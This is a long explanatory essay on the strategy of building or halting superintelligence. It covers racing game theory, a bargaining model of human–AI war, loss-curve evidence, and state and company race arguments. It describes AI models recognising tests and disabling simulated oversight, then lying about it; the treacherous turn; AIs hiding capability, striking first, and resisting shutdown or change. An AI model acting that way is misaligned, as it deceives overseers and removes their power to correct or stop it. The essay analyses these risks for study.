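# Build superintelligence first or halt: the strategic logic of acting before machines can

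## What does it mean for humans to move first?

Superintelligence is a hypothetical AI that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains. Nobody has built one, so for now people decide whether it gets built and on what terms. Much of the strategic debate about that decision goes back to a comparison the philosopher Nick Bostrom made in *Superintelligence* (2014). Gorillas are stronger than people, but their fate now depends more on us than on them because we have cleverer brains. If machines came to surpass human intelligence, our fate would depend on them in the same way.

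Unlike gorillas, which had no say in how humans turned out, humans have the advantage of making the machines. Bostrom's preface puts this as "we get to build the stuff". The better-known wording, "we get to make the first move", comes from the book description that the Oxford Martin School (2014) published, and the school's launch notice attributes it to Bostrom.

### What the move consists of

Moving first means deciding whether to build superintelligence at all, and when, which determines how much safety research comes before it. People also choose what goals they try to give it and decide, deliberately or by default, whether a company, a government, some wider body, or nobody will command it. Unlike a first mover in chess or in a market, whose opponent already has its own aims, humans can shape what the other side will want.

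The problem of alignment is whether the shaping works. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines alignment as the propensity of an AI system to use its capabilities in line with human intentions, values or norms. The definition doesn't specify whose intentions count, and a system can serve its developer while working against everyone else. Developers train a system on examples and feedback rather than writing a goal into it, so they have to find out afterward what it learned. In one experiment described in the report, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always sat in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. It had learned to reach a location, which during training was always the same as collecting the coin.

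Timing is also hard to choose, because superintelligence may quickly follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most cognitive work about as well as capable humans. AI research is cognitive work. Once AI systems do most of it, better systems arrive sooner and do the research better still. Rapid progress of this kind, with AI systems improving AI systems, is called an intelligence explosion. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025), a survey of expert opinion, reports that proponents of this idea expect the abilities of human researchers to stop limiting the pace, and think even shortages of computing power may ease as AI speeds up the design and production of chips. That last step is conjecture. But if anything like this happens, the time to decide about superintelligence falls before AGI or very soon after it, and people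 may not recognise the moment as it passes.

### Why there might be only one chance

Bostrom thought it looked as though humanity would "only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence, once it existed, would prevent people from replacing it or changing its preferences. That is true only if the superintelligence has both a reason to resist and the ability to succeed.

An AI could have a reason to get rid of people without any malice toward them. In an interview with Kathleen Miles, in *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, Bostrom imagined an AI whose only goal is to make paper clips. It would make fewer if somebody switched it off, so it would do better with no people around. Capping the order doesn't solve the problem, because an AI told to make 100 clips a day for ten days can still raise its odds of hitting the target exactly by removing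 anyone who might interfere.

Bostrom argues that testing an AI while it is still weak enough to correct cannot show whether it is safe. His argument, the "treacherous turn", appears in a passage of the book that circulates as *Nick Bostrom on the Dangers of Superintelligent Machines*. A weak AI with bad goals gains by cooperating, since misbehaviour would get it shut down or rebuilt, so it produces the same good test results as a safe one. Once it is strong, it no longer needs to cooperate. In another version, the AI need not plan any deception at first. If its goal is to make the project's sponsor happy, it might pursue that goal for years by being helpful, until it becomes capable enough to implant electrodes in the sponsor's brain.

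This argument was purely theoretical in 2014, but by 2026 there was evidence for part of it. Bengio and colleagues reported in February 2026 that models regularly recognise evaluation prompts as tests, and that in laboratory settings some had disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. They judged that the systems of the time were not yet capable of causing loss of control, an outcome in which humans can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their interests. By July, Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) were describing control-undermining capabilities and behaviours as a major practical challenge to safety testing in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*. These findings show that tests can mislead, as the treacherous turn assumes, but they do not establish that a system holds a stable hidden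 goal and is waiting to act on it.

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) separates checkpoints before superintelligence from checkpoints after it, and finds little promise in trying to stop a superintelligence that already exists. The paper argues that such a system could acquire resources without human help, gain access to weapons by hacking, and prepare in advance for attempts to shut it down. This is persuasive, but it relies heavily on the definition of superintelligence, since anything that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains also exceeds them at hacking and persuasion. A system with great strengths and some serious gaps might still be stoppable, and the first dangerous system could be of that kind.

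The idea that humans get a single chance also depends on a fairly sharp transition. Bostrom told Miles that a slower transition might produce many systems of roughly comparable ability, with none in sole charge. In that case people would get a series of smaller chances, though they could waste those too. The safety report describes a passive loss of control, in which societies come to rely on AI for so many decisions that human control erodes without any system seizing it. Experts disagree about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others expect that AI will never have the necessary capabilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time.

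### Three contests

This report has so far treated humans as a single player, but companies and governments will make the first move, and they have rivals. This produces three contests, which people often confuse.

Humans move before superintelligence because it does not exist yet, and the stake is whether they keep the power to correct and stop what they build. For a developer or state, being first means having the system before its rivals do, which gives it a first-mover advantage. Developers compete for revenue, talent, investment and perhaps a lasting technical lead, while states compete for security and military power.

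In the extreme case, moving first brings a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to get its way against all rivals and keep doing so. Amadori and colleagues report that those who expect such a lead think its holder could easily neutralise everyone else's defences. Whether the first developer would gain one is disputed. The holder could also be the AI itself. Bostrom uses the term this way, and says that any attempt to stop an AI in that position will fail. So even if a state builds superintelligence before its rival, the AI could be the one with the decisive advantage.

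Suppose a company has trained a new model and planned six months of testing, then learns that a competitor will launch in three. It cuts its tests to two months and launches first. This was a good decision against the competitor but a bad one for humans facing machines, because it gave up four months in which somebody might have found a dangerous flaw while people could still fix it. The competitor now has a reason to shorten its own tests. If the competitor is in another country, the first company's government may count the early launch as a gain for national security. Bengio and colleagues, in the safety report, call this pattern a race to the bottom, in which competition drives each party to reduce its precautions step by step to gain an advantage.

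The contests do not always conflict. The Singapore document, which had contributors from 13 countries, accepts that companies and nations compete on AI capabilities but describes research on managing the risks as often an "area of mutual interest", at least where it does not involve sensitive intellectual property. A better method for detecting deception in a model is useful to anyone who has it, and whoever finds it may lose little by sharing it.

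### Prevention and pre-emption

People sometimes call it pre-emption when they urge humanity to act before machines can. Strictly, a pre-emptive action responds to an imminent attack, while a preventive action targets a party that the actor expects to grow stronger. Israel's strike on Egyptian airfields in June 1967 is the textbook case of pre-emption, although historians argue over how close an Egyptian attack was. Israel's bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981 was preventive, because Iraq had no nuclear weapon and Israel acted to stop it from getting one.

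The human case is preventive in the strict sense, because no superintelligence exists and so none is about to attack. If engineers caught an existing system trying to escape their control, shutting it down would be pre-emptive. The human case is also an unusual kind of prevention. In 1981 Israel faced an existing state that could retaliate, whereas humanity can prevent the stronger party from arising by not building it, and no opponent yet exists that could resist or bargain.

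Prevention relies on a forecast, and if the forecast is wrong, halting AI development gives up the technology's benefits unnecessarily. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) argues that a world without superintelligence is itself dangerous, because disease, ageing and other causes kill about 170,000 people a day. Waiting for proof of danger carries the opposite risk, because if Bostrom was right that there is only one chance, proof could arrive too late to act on.

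The same distinction applies between states, where the consequences could be more violent. A government that fears a rival's lead might consider preventive action against the rival's data centres. That would be a move against another state, and it could leave humans no safer from machines.

### Two games

Game theory can help explain why developers who would all prefer caution might race anyway. A payoff is a number for how much a player values an outcome. A player's best reply is the choice that gives it the highest payoff, given what the other player does. A Nash equilibrium is a pair of choices that are best replies to each other, so neither player gains by changing its choice alone.

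Two hypothetical developers, A and B, can each show restraint or race. The payoffs are invented, and each cell lists A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B restrains itself, A gets 3 by doing the same and 4 by racing. If B races, A gets 0 by restraining itself and 1 by racing. A does better by racing in both cases, and the same is true for B. This is a prisoner's dilemma: the only Nash equilibrium is for both to race and get 1 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. Promising restraint does not solve the problem, since each side gains by breaking the promise. The only solution is to change the payoffs, for example with a penalty for racing that both sides expect someone to enforce.

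Now lower one value. Racing alone brings 2 where it used to bring 4.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each side now does best to restrain itself if the other does, and to race if the other races. The game therefore has two equilibria, mutual restraint and mutual racing, and both sides prefer the first. Game theorists call this a coordination game (also a stag hunt or trust dilemma). Each side's choice depends on what it expects of the other. If A thinks B will restrain itself with probability *p*, restraint is worth 3*p* to A on average, and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Restraint is better when *p* is above one half. Neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word, so credible information about what the other is doing can be enough for both to choose restraint.

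Which of the two games developers are in depends partly on what they believe about control. Suppose that sole possession of a superintelligence is worth 4 to a developer that keeps control of it and 0 to one that loses control. If the developer puts its chance of keeping control at *c*, racing alone is worth 4*c*. With the other payoffs held fixed, restraint is the best reply to restraint whenever *c* is below three quarters, so a developer that thinks its chances are even is in the game shown in the second table. But the two sides may disagree about *c*. If B is confident of keeping control, B races whatever A does, and A's best reply is then to race too, however much A fears losing control, so one confident developer is enough to rule out mutual restraint. Formal models of the race add degrees of safety, differences in capability and secrecy, but a two-by-two table is enough to show this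 dependence on beliefs about control.

### Build or stop

Amadori and colleagues describe a "dominance doctrine", whose adherents expect the first developer of superintelligence to gain overwhelming power, and an "extinction doctrine", whose adherents expect humanity to lose control of it. The two camps largely agree about how fast and how far AI will advance, but disagree about whether the operators of a superintelligence could control it. Someone who thinks they could has reason to want the right people to build it first, while someone who doubts this has reason to want nobody to build it until it can be controlled. Adherents of a third view, the "replacement doctrine", expect AI to take over much human work without giving anyone mastery of the world or ending humanity, so they have less reason to care who moves first.

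Bostrom does not fit neatly on either side. In the interview with Miles, he said that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely, perhaps wait another generation or two to check its reasoning, and then go ahead. He added that humanity lacked the ability to pause. In his 2026 paper, many of the assumptions he tests favour moving quickly to AGI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. That analysis counts only the interests of people now alive. He leaves future generations for separate work, but notes that counting them can in theory justify even very long delays if the delays reduce the risk of extinction.

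*Superintelligence* begins with a fable about sparrows who decide that an owl would be a great help around the nest. One sparrow suggests learning to tame owls first, but most of the others think finding an egg will be hard enough and fly off to look for one. The two or three who stay behind to work on taming find it very difficult, especially with no owl to practise on. People who would use the first move to halt side with the sparrows who stayed, while those who would use it to build can reply that taming will not get far without an owl and that the rest of the flock is already looking for one.

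## Why might humans lose the chance to act first?

Humans can act first only while they can still stop the machines they build. If AI systems gain power quickly, people might be able to win a conflict with them at first but not later, and both sides could see the change coming. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* (2025), the philosopher Simon Goldstein argues that expecting this shift could itself cause a war. He bases this on a model that political scientists use to explain wars between states.

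### Why fighting is usually a mistake

The model goes back to the political scientist James Fearon's 1995 article "Rationalist Explanations for War", which set out to explain why wars happen at all. War destroys things that both sides want. Two governments that could foresee the result would do better to divide things the same way without fighting.

Suppose A and B both want a pot of resources worth 1. If they fight, A wins with probability *p*, the winner takes the pot, and the war destroys a share *d* of it. Fighting is therefore worth *p*(1 − *d*) to A on average and (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*) to B. Each side will accept any peaceful share larger than its value from fighting, so A must get at least *p*(1 − *d*) and can't get more than 1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *d*). The difference between these limits is *d*, so the range of possible deals is as large as the share the war would destroy. If A wins with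 probability 0.8 and war destroys a fifth of the pot, both sides prefer peace at any share for A between 0.64 and 0.84. Game Theory 101's *The Algebraic Bargaining Model of War* shows that such a range exists whatever the odds of winning, provided that war destroys something.

A war between rational parties therefore needs some further cause, such as disagreement about who would win. If humans put their own chance at 0.8 and AIs put theirs at 0.6, humans want at least 0.64 of the pot and AIs want at least 0.48, which together exceed the whole pot. Goldstein thinks such disagreement is likely. Scores on multiple-choice tests do not translate into odds in a conflict, nobody has fought such a war before, and people who regard AI as a mere tool may treat their own victory as certain. In November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues,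 2026), from the evaluation organisation METR, reported that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure.

### When one side is gaining strength

A deal can also fail when both sides agree about the odds, if those odds are about to change. In the model, power is the chance of winning, and a power shift is a change in that chance over time. The side losing power knows that the other can reopen any agreement later, from a better position.

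In an example with invented numbers, humans and AIs divide a new pot worth 1 in each of two rounds. A war in the first round would settle both rounds and destroy a fifth of each pot, and humans would win it with probability 0.8. If humans keep the peace, their chance of winning a war falls before the second round, and AIs then concede no more than humans could expect to get by fighting.

| Value to humans | Later chance 0.3 | Later chance 0.5 |
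|---|---|---|
| War now (2 × 0.64) | 1.28 | 1.28 |
| Peace: the most they can get in round one | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Peace: their war value in round two | 0.24 | 0.40 |
| Peace in total, at most | 1.24 | 1.40 |

If humans' chance of winning a war will drop below 0.35, they do better to fight now, even if AIs offer them the entire first pot. If it will drop only to 0.5, peace can be worth more to them than war. But even with a drop to 0.3, humans could do better at peace if war destroyed more than about 23% of each pot.

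Both sides would do better without the war in the first column. If humans got 0.7 of the pot in each round and AIs got 0.3, humans would have 1.40 in total and AIs 0.60, instead of the 1.28 and 0.32 they can expect from war. But by the second round AIs could win 0.56 on average by fighting, so they would have no reason to settle for 0.3. Humans can see this in advance, so they cannot rely on a promise of 0.7. This is a commitment problem, in which a deal that both sides prefer to conflict fails because one side cannot be trusted to keep it later. Better information does not solve it. The same logic applies between states, and *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* finds a significant risk of war between them before any state has superintelligence.

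*A high-level model of AI bargaining* raises the possibility that advanced AIs could make credible commitments that humans cannot. Such commitments would help AIs bargain with one another, but humans would need a way to check that a promise is built into a system and that later training won't remove it. Existing methods for looking inside models are far from providing that assurance.

Some bargains themselves shift the balance of power. Goldstein compares them to deals over high ground such as the Golan Heights, which leave whoever gets the land better placed for the next war. Suppose humans would beat AIs with probability 0.5, or 0.8 if the AIs had an off-switch. AIs could insist on 0.40 of the pot before the switch existed but only 0.16 afterwards. Humans might promise to keep giving them 0.40, but the promise would not be credible because nothing would hold humans to it once the switch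 was in place. A right to self-improvement creates the reverse problem, because AIs allowed to improve themselves a little would become a little stronger and could then demand more. Goldstein sees no obvious compromise on either point.

The weaker side also has a reason to behave badly. Governments that bluff usually exaggerate their strength to get better terms, but a side that is weak now and expects to be strong later can gain by understating how strong it will become. In the example, AIs that know the human chance will fall to 0.3 want humans to believe it will fall only to 0.5. If humans believe this, the AIs can take 0.76 in the second round alone, against 0.32 from a war in the first. Bostrom's treacherous turn describes the same behaviour, and in the bargaining model AIs have a motive for it even without unusual malice. There is only partial evidence that models could carry out such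 a deception. METR's *Notes* lists a November 2026 study that compared 19 tests of alignment with 36 tests of capability. It found that recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because an environment looked fake or a task looked like bait. Models would need this skill, among others, to deceive their testers, but the study does not establish that they use it to hide what they can do.

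AIs that expect an attack may also strike first. If surprise raised their chance of winning from 0.2 to 0.3, the war would be worth 0.48 to them instead of 0.32. They could still get more from peace, but not if humans are going to attack anyway. Humans who realize this have a reason to attack sooner, which gives the AIs a reason to attack sooner still. Thomas Schelling, the economist who studied nuclear strategy, called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. It makes the argument dangerous to act on openly, because a government that announced it would destroy any AI system above some level of ability would give systems near that level a reason to hide how capable they are.

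Goldstein adds that such a war would be hard to limit. Human enemies often stop at lines that both can recognise, such as a coastline or the difference between conventional and nuclear weapons, and each side spares the other's civilians partly to protect its own. AIs might have no civilians, cities or territory for humans to spare. He suggests creating some symmetry, perhaps by giving AIs a territory such as Antarctica. In his own model, though, a war without limits also leaves more room for a deal, because it would be more destructive.

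### How fast might the shift be?

The speed of a shift in power matters. Goldstein cites later work in which Fearon argues that rational parties may be able to keep revising their bargain when power changes smoothly. A sudden jump gives them no chance to do so.

He has three reasons to expect AI power to grow quickly. Scaling laws, which describe how models improve with more data and computing power, have held over many orders of magnitude, so developers who spend more can expect better systems. Some abilities have also appeared abruptly as models grew. And AI systems increasingly help build AI systems, which could produce an intelligence explosion. The first reason implies steady growth, so the argument for a sudden shift depends on the other two.

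In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published data that bear on all of them. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the company's results in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. OpenAI scored 13 models, going back to GPT-3.5, on one fixed sample of its own code. The score is log-perplexity, also called loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text it has not seen, so lower is better. A METR analysis, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), fitted two straight lines to the results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times faster. Other ways of fitting the trend give four to ten times, according to *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (Techkoll, 2026).

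Loss has fallen fairly steadily while the models' abilities have arrived suddenly, which is the pattern Goldstein worries about. A Chinese account of the post, 虎嗅's *留给人类的时间不多了，AI领域2027年或迎来“雪崩式”加速* (2026), puts GPT-3.5's loss at about 0.99 and GPT-4's at about 0.91. Below 0.8, models acquired transformative abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity, and at about 0.76 they began producing a run of original results on open mathematical problems. Another abrupt change might come between 0.70 and 0.68. A Taiwanese newspaper report, 自由時報's *OpenAI公開內部模型數據0.732 首席科學家示警AI最快2027年加速自我研發* (2026), says an unreleased model had already reached 0.732. At the post-February rate, loss would fall from there to 0.70 in about two and a half months and to 0.68 in four. There are also signs of the feedback loop. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed on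 their own rose from 23% to 46%. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of advances in AI research could come around 2027.

There are reasons to doubt that AI progress as a whole has sped up sevenfold. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, and loss does not capture the gains from it. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models with about the same loss but scores of 127 and 149 on a capability index. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) observes that OpenAI's pretraining barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, while its models became far more capable by other means. So the curve understates earlier progress where it is flat and exaggerates the change where it bends. Techkoll reports that two broad indices of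 capability show no matching break in 2026.

The bend may also be a one-off. In *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, fixed the problem, and then applied two years of accumulated research at once. A company catching up this way would show a steep drop for a while, then a slower one. Mowshowitz also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the curve's shape comes from how OpenAI measured it, but he doubts this.

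Anthropic's data add a little evidence that progress has sped up. In December its chief science officer published the company's own curve in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Techkoll reports that Anthropic's loss also appears to have fallen faster in 2026, though less clearly than OpenAI's, and that the two series cannot be compared directly because they use different data. METR estimated that Anthropic's benchmark progress had been 1.9 times faster since October 2025, according to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026). METR thought AI had probably driven much of the gain but had no decisive evidence. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread that a pseudonymous writer began in 2024, suggests that Anthropic may simply have had the same one-time boost that OpenAI had a year earlier, when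 its models' pace of improvement roughly doubled as it introduced reasoning models.

Progress in 2026 was certainly fast, but it remains unsettled whether AI is now speeding up its own development. No one can convert a fall in loss into a fall in humanity's chance of winning a conflict, which is the figure required for the model. In the two-round example, the case for fighting depends on whether that chance ends up above or below 0.35, and the data are not nearly precise enough to determine this.

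### Where the model may not fit

Goldstein limits his argument to AI with roughly human-level power, which he regards as a wide middle range. People could ignore a much weaker system, and a much stronger one could ignore people rather than bargain with them. The model therefore does not strictly cover a conflict with superintelligence, but it could cover the period before superintelligence if people and human-level systems both expect it to arrive. If humans' chance of winning a later war is near zero, peace in the example is worth about 1 to them, well below the 1.28 from war now.

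Humans have a less destructive option than the war this example seems to favor. The example takes the power shift as given, but in reality people decide whether to train the next model. If they held their chance of winning at 0.8, they could count on at least 0.64 in each round. That equals the value of war without any fighting, and any deal above that minimum would be better. Goldstein recommends capping AI capabilities and limiting how far AI systems can improve AI systems. People who believe that nobody could control a superintelligence have a further reason to want such limits.

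A badly designed cap could make matters worse, though. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, examine a rule against training models with lower loss. They think such a rule would be good on balance but warn that companies could keep discovering better training methods without using them. If a company then broke the rule, or someone stole the methods, capabilities could jump suddenly, which is the most dangerous kind of shift in the bargaining model. Larsen and colleagues also find it plausible that existing pretrained models are good enough for further training to turn one into a superhuman AI researcher, in which case a cap on loss alone would not keep the balance of power from shifting.

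The model also assumes that AIs would act as one side, with goals opposed to humanity's. Goldstein argues that developers cannot reliably choose the goals their systems learn, and that almost any goal is easier to reach with more power and resources. To coordinate, AIs might pool money in cryptocurrencies, vote in online polls or begin with strikes at the companies that use them. He adds that they could fight without a government, through a guerrilla campaign or a single capable agent. He offers no example of AIs having formed such a faction. Systems that belong to rival companies and countries may have more in common with their owners than with one another, so a real conflict might have humans and AIs on both sides. "Humanity's chance of winning" would then have no clear meaning. The assumption is easiest to defend for many copies of one model, which would share whatever goals its training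 produced.

Machines also depend on people for chips and electricity, so AIs that won a war might wreck what keeps them running. If AIs that won in the second round lost 60% of the pot instead of 20%, their war value would drop from 0.56 to 0.28, and they would accept deals that leave humans as much as 0.72, up from 0.44. Humans would still be sure of only 0.24, so dependence makes a generous settlement possible but doesn't guarantee one. The dependence would also end if robots came to run the factories and power stations, and if both sides can foresee that, it is one more power shift for them to fear.

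### Changing the payoffs

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Goldstein and the legal scholar Peter Salib argue that people should give AIs some legal rights to protect humans. They model humanity and a human-level AI with misaligned goals as two players who can each attack the other or leave it alone. By default, this is a prisoner's dilemma. With the same invented payoffs as in the developers' version, a side gets 4 from a surprise attack and each side gets 3 from mutual peace, but both attack and get 1 each.

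In their view, a right not to be harmed would do little good, because humans would still gain by violating it. They propose giving AIs the private-law rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for damages, which corporations already have. AIs and humans could then make many small trades over a long period, and a side that attacked would lose all the later ones. If trade adds 2 to each side's payoff from mutual peace, that payoff rises to 5, while a surprise attack still yields only 4. Each side then does best by staying peaceful if the other does, which turns the prisoner's dilemma into a coordination game.

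However, each side's best response to an attack is still to attack. With these numbers, keeping the peace makes sense for each side only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. AIs might reasonably doubt that humans will, since a legislature that grants rights can repeal them. The game is also very simple, with one humanity, one AI and a single choice made with full information. Real humans would disagree about honouring the bargain, and one group could attack while the others were still trading.

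The power shift is a greater difficulty. If AIs grow stronger until a surprise attack is worth 6 to them, a trading relationship worth 5 no longer protects humans. Defenders of the proposal can appeal to comparative advantage, the economic principle that even a party that is better at everything gains from trade, because its time is limited. But the weaker party may still not earn enough to live on. Farmers stopped keeping horses after tractors arrived because the horses, though they could still pull ploughs, were no longer worth the feed and land. AIs might come to see human labour the same way, and the right to own property would make this happen sooner, since they could spend their earnings on their own chips and power stations.

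## Why do some want to build superintelligence first?

Goldstein's remedy, a cap on AI capabilities, works only if every serious developer observes it. People who think that will never happen often conclude that a careful or democratic builder should reach superintelligence before a worse one does. Their argument has five premises:

1. Someone will build superintelligence soon, whatever any one developer or state decides.
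2. The first to build it will gain lasting power over everyone else.
3. The builder will be able to control it.
4. Some builders would use that power much better than others.
5. Racing raises the better builder's chance of being first by enough to justify the extra risk of catastrophe.

The case for building superintelligence first depends on all five assumptions. If nobody else is about to build it, a builder who would use it better than others can take its time. If coming first brings no lasting power, a country or company can recover from coming second. If the builder can't control the system, the AI ends up with the power and it hardly matters who built it. If every builder would use the power about equally well, none has a reason to race the others. And if racing is dangerous enough, even the best builder should slow down and accept a greater chance of losing.

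How much risk is worth taking to build superintelligence first depends on how bad a rival's victory would be. Suppose a win for the better builder is worth 100, a win for the worse builder is worth 40, and losing control is worth 0 whoever wins. If the better builder comes first with probability *q*, and the winner loses control with probability *r*, the expected value is (1 − *r*)(100*q* + 40(1 − *q*)). The table uses invented probabilities, and its last column repeats the calculation with the worse builder's win worth 80.

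| | *q* | *r* | Bad rival (40) | Milder rival (80) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither races | 0.5 | 0.1 | 63.0 | 81.0 |
| Only the better builder races | 0.8 | 0.2 | 70.4 | 76.8 |
| Both race | 0.5 | 0.2 | 56.0 | 72.0 |
| Only the worse builder races | 0.2 | 0.2 | 41.6 | 67.2 |

Against the bad rival, racing alone is better than not racing, and would remain so until the risk of losing control reached about 28%. Against the milder rival, racing does more harm than good, even though it adds 30 percentage points to the chance of being first and only 10 to the risk of losing control. The calculation assigns both builders the same risk of losing control. Someone who thinks the better builder is also more careful would assign it a lower risk, which strengthens the case for racing.

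The rival's reaction matters too. Mateusz, writing for the research group Convergence Analysis, points out that finishing a race ahead of China doesn't necessarily leave the winner better off than if there had been no race. In the table, when both sides race, the better builder's odds return to where they started and the risk doubles. Advocates usually answer that China would race anyway. If so, the choice is between the bottom two rows, and the better builder should join the race in both columns.

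### The race between states

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made the best-known case for the United States building superintelligence first in *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of his essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, and to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade. He draws a comparison with the 1991 Gulf War, in which a US-led coalition with a technological lead of 20 to 30 years beat the world's fourth-largest army in a 100-hour ground war, losing 292 people to Iraq's 20,000 to 50,000. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be just as decisive, and might even let the leader find and disable a rival's nuclear weapons. Critics dispute this claim more than any other part of his argument.

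He expected China to be a serious competitor once its leaders understood what was at stake. Over the previous decade China had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total, so it could probably build the largest data centres faster. He thought it could also steal the algorithms, because security at American labs was so poor that infiltrating them would be trivial.

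He thinks a treaty would not remove the danger, because the gains from cheating would be too large. The arms-control agreements of the 1980s left the United States and the Soviet Union with thousands of warheads each, so neither could gain much from a secret programme to build more. If a few months' lead in AI could bring dominance, a small secret programme might be enough to achieve it. But this argument relies on the same disputed claim about how much power a lead confers. If that claim is wrong, cheating is less tempting and a treaty is easier to keep.

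Aschenbrenner wants America to win because he wants to preserve a society that can experiment and correct its mistakes. He says he doesn't know what the right values are, so his argument doesn't depend on America having them. A dictator with superintelligence could permanently prevent such correction, because robot soldiers and police would never join a rebellion. This is a good reason to fear a dictator with that power, but less of a reason to trust anyone else with it. Aschenbrenner himself writes that it will be hard for anyone to resist the temptation to use it. Mateusz warns that a race could concentrate power in a small group of officials and developers, eroding the democracy it was meant to protect.

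In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), which advises Congress, gave the idea official backing. All 12 commissioners approved its *2024 Report to Congress*, whose first recommendation was that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. The USCC wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data-centre companies, and a "DX" rating for AI equipment, the highest priority rating for defence orders. It described AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to superintelligence than to what most people mean by AGI.

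The commission reasoned that a country with a lead in key technologies, especially those with first-mover advantages, would tip the balance of power in its favour and profit far into the century. This claim is weaker than Aschenbrenner's, since a country can gain from a shift in the balance without dominating everyone else. It justifies competing, but doesn't obviously justify accepting a greater risk of catastrophe. The commission also found that the United States was ahead in most of the components of AI. According to Mateusz, the journalist Garrison Lovely pointed out that the commission cited no evidence that China's government was seeking AGI to gain a decisive advantage. If China was not, an American crash programme might start a race that the commission thought was already under way.

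In Axios' *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025), an interviewer asked commissioner Michael Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI. Kuiken replied that he would rather the US government had the capability than the Chinese government. He acknowledged risks "along the way" that people would have to confront. But his preference is relevant only if one of the two governments can control the system.

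### The companies' founding argument

In May 2015 Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly couldn't be stopped from developing AI. Since it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". In the email, which appears in Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI*, he proposed a Manhattan Project for AI whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit. OpenAI launched that December.

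During a later legal dispute with Musk, OpenAI (2024) published more of the founders' correspondence. In July 2017 Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder, sent Musk a plan to have the best AI results every year and to "lock down an overwhelming hardware advantage". According to the plan, enough money would give OpenAI a real chance of setting "the initial conditions under which AGI is born". Nine days later Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Greg Brockman, another co-founder, replied that OpenAI should change from a nonprofit to a for-profit company and then, at a date not yet set, to a government project. So the founders were already connecting competition with Google to competition with China.

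Anthropic gives two reasons for building a technology it considers dangerous. The first is that safety research needs the most advanced models. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) argues that many of the most serious problems may appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. The second is that, if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to others. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues call this strategy a "calculated bet" in *Claude's Constitution*, the document Anthropic uses to shape its models' values.

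This argument rests on fewer assumptions than the national one. A company can study frontier models, show that precautions are practical and influence regulation from second place, and it need not expect the winner to dominate the world. But the argument does assume that AI is coming regardless, and each company that acts on that belief helps make it true. OpenAI began as an alternative to Google, some of its staff left to found Anthropic, and Musk started xAI in 2023. Nobody can say how fast AI would have advanced without them. Anthropic acknowledges the problem and says it must make every effort to keep research motivated by safety from speeding up the deployment of dangerous technology.

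In *Core views*, Anthropic considers the possibility that AI safety is essentially unsolvable. In that case, it would gather evidence of this and "sound the alarm" so that institutions could stop the development of dangerous AI. This plan makes the bet more reasonable, because working at the frontier is also a way to find out whether superintelligence can be controlled. But Anthropic also warns that the signs may be sudden and hard to spot, and that the worst case may look like the best case until very powerful systems exist. Anthropic would then sound the alarm late, and would have to convince competitors who had made no such plan that they should stop.

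### A lead as time for safety

Aschenbrenner accepts that there will be extreme safety risks while AI is rapidly improving AI, but argues that racing early would give the leader time to deal with them. The leader might delay for six months at a critical point, or move much of its computing power from making the system stronger to making it safe. A two-year lead would allow it to do both, but with a two-month lead it could do neither without falling behind.

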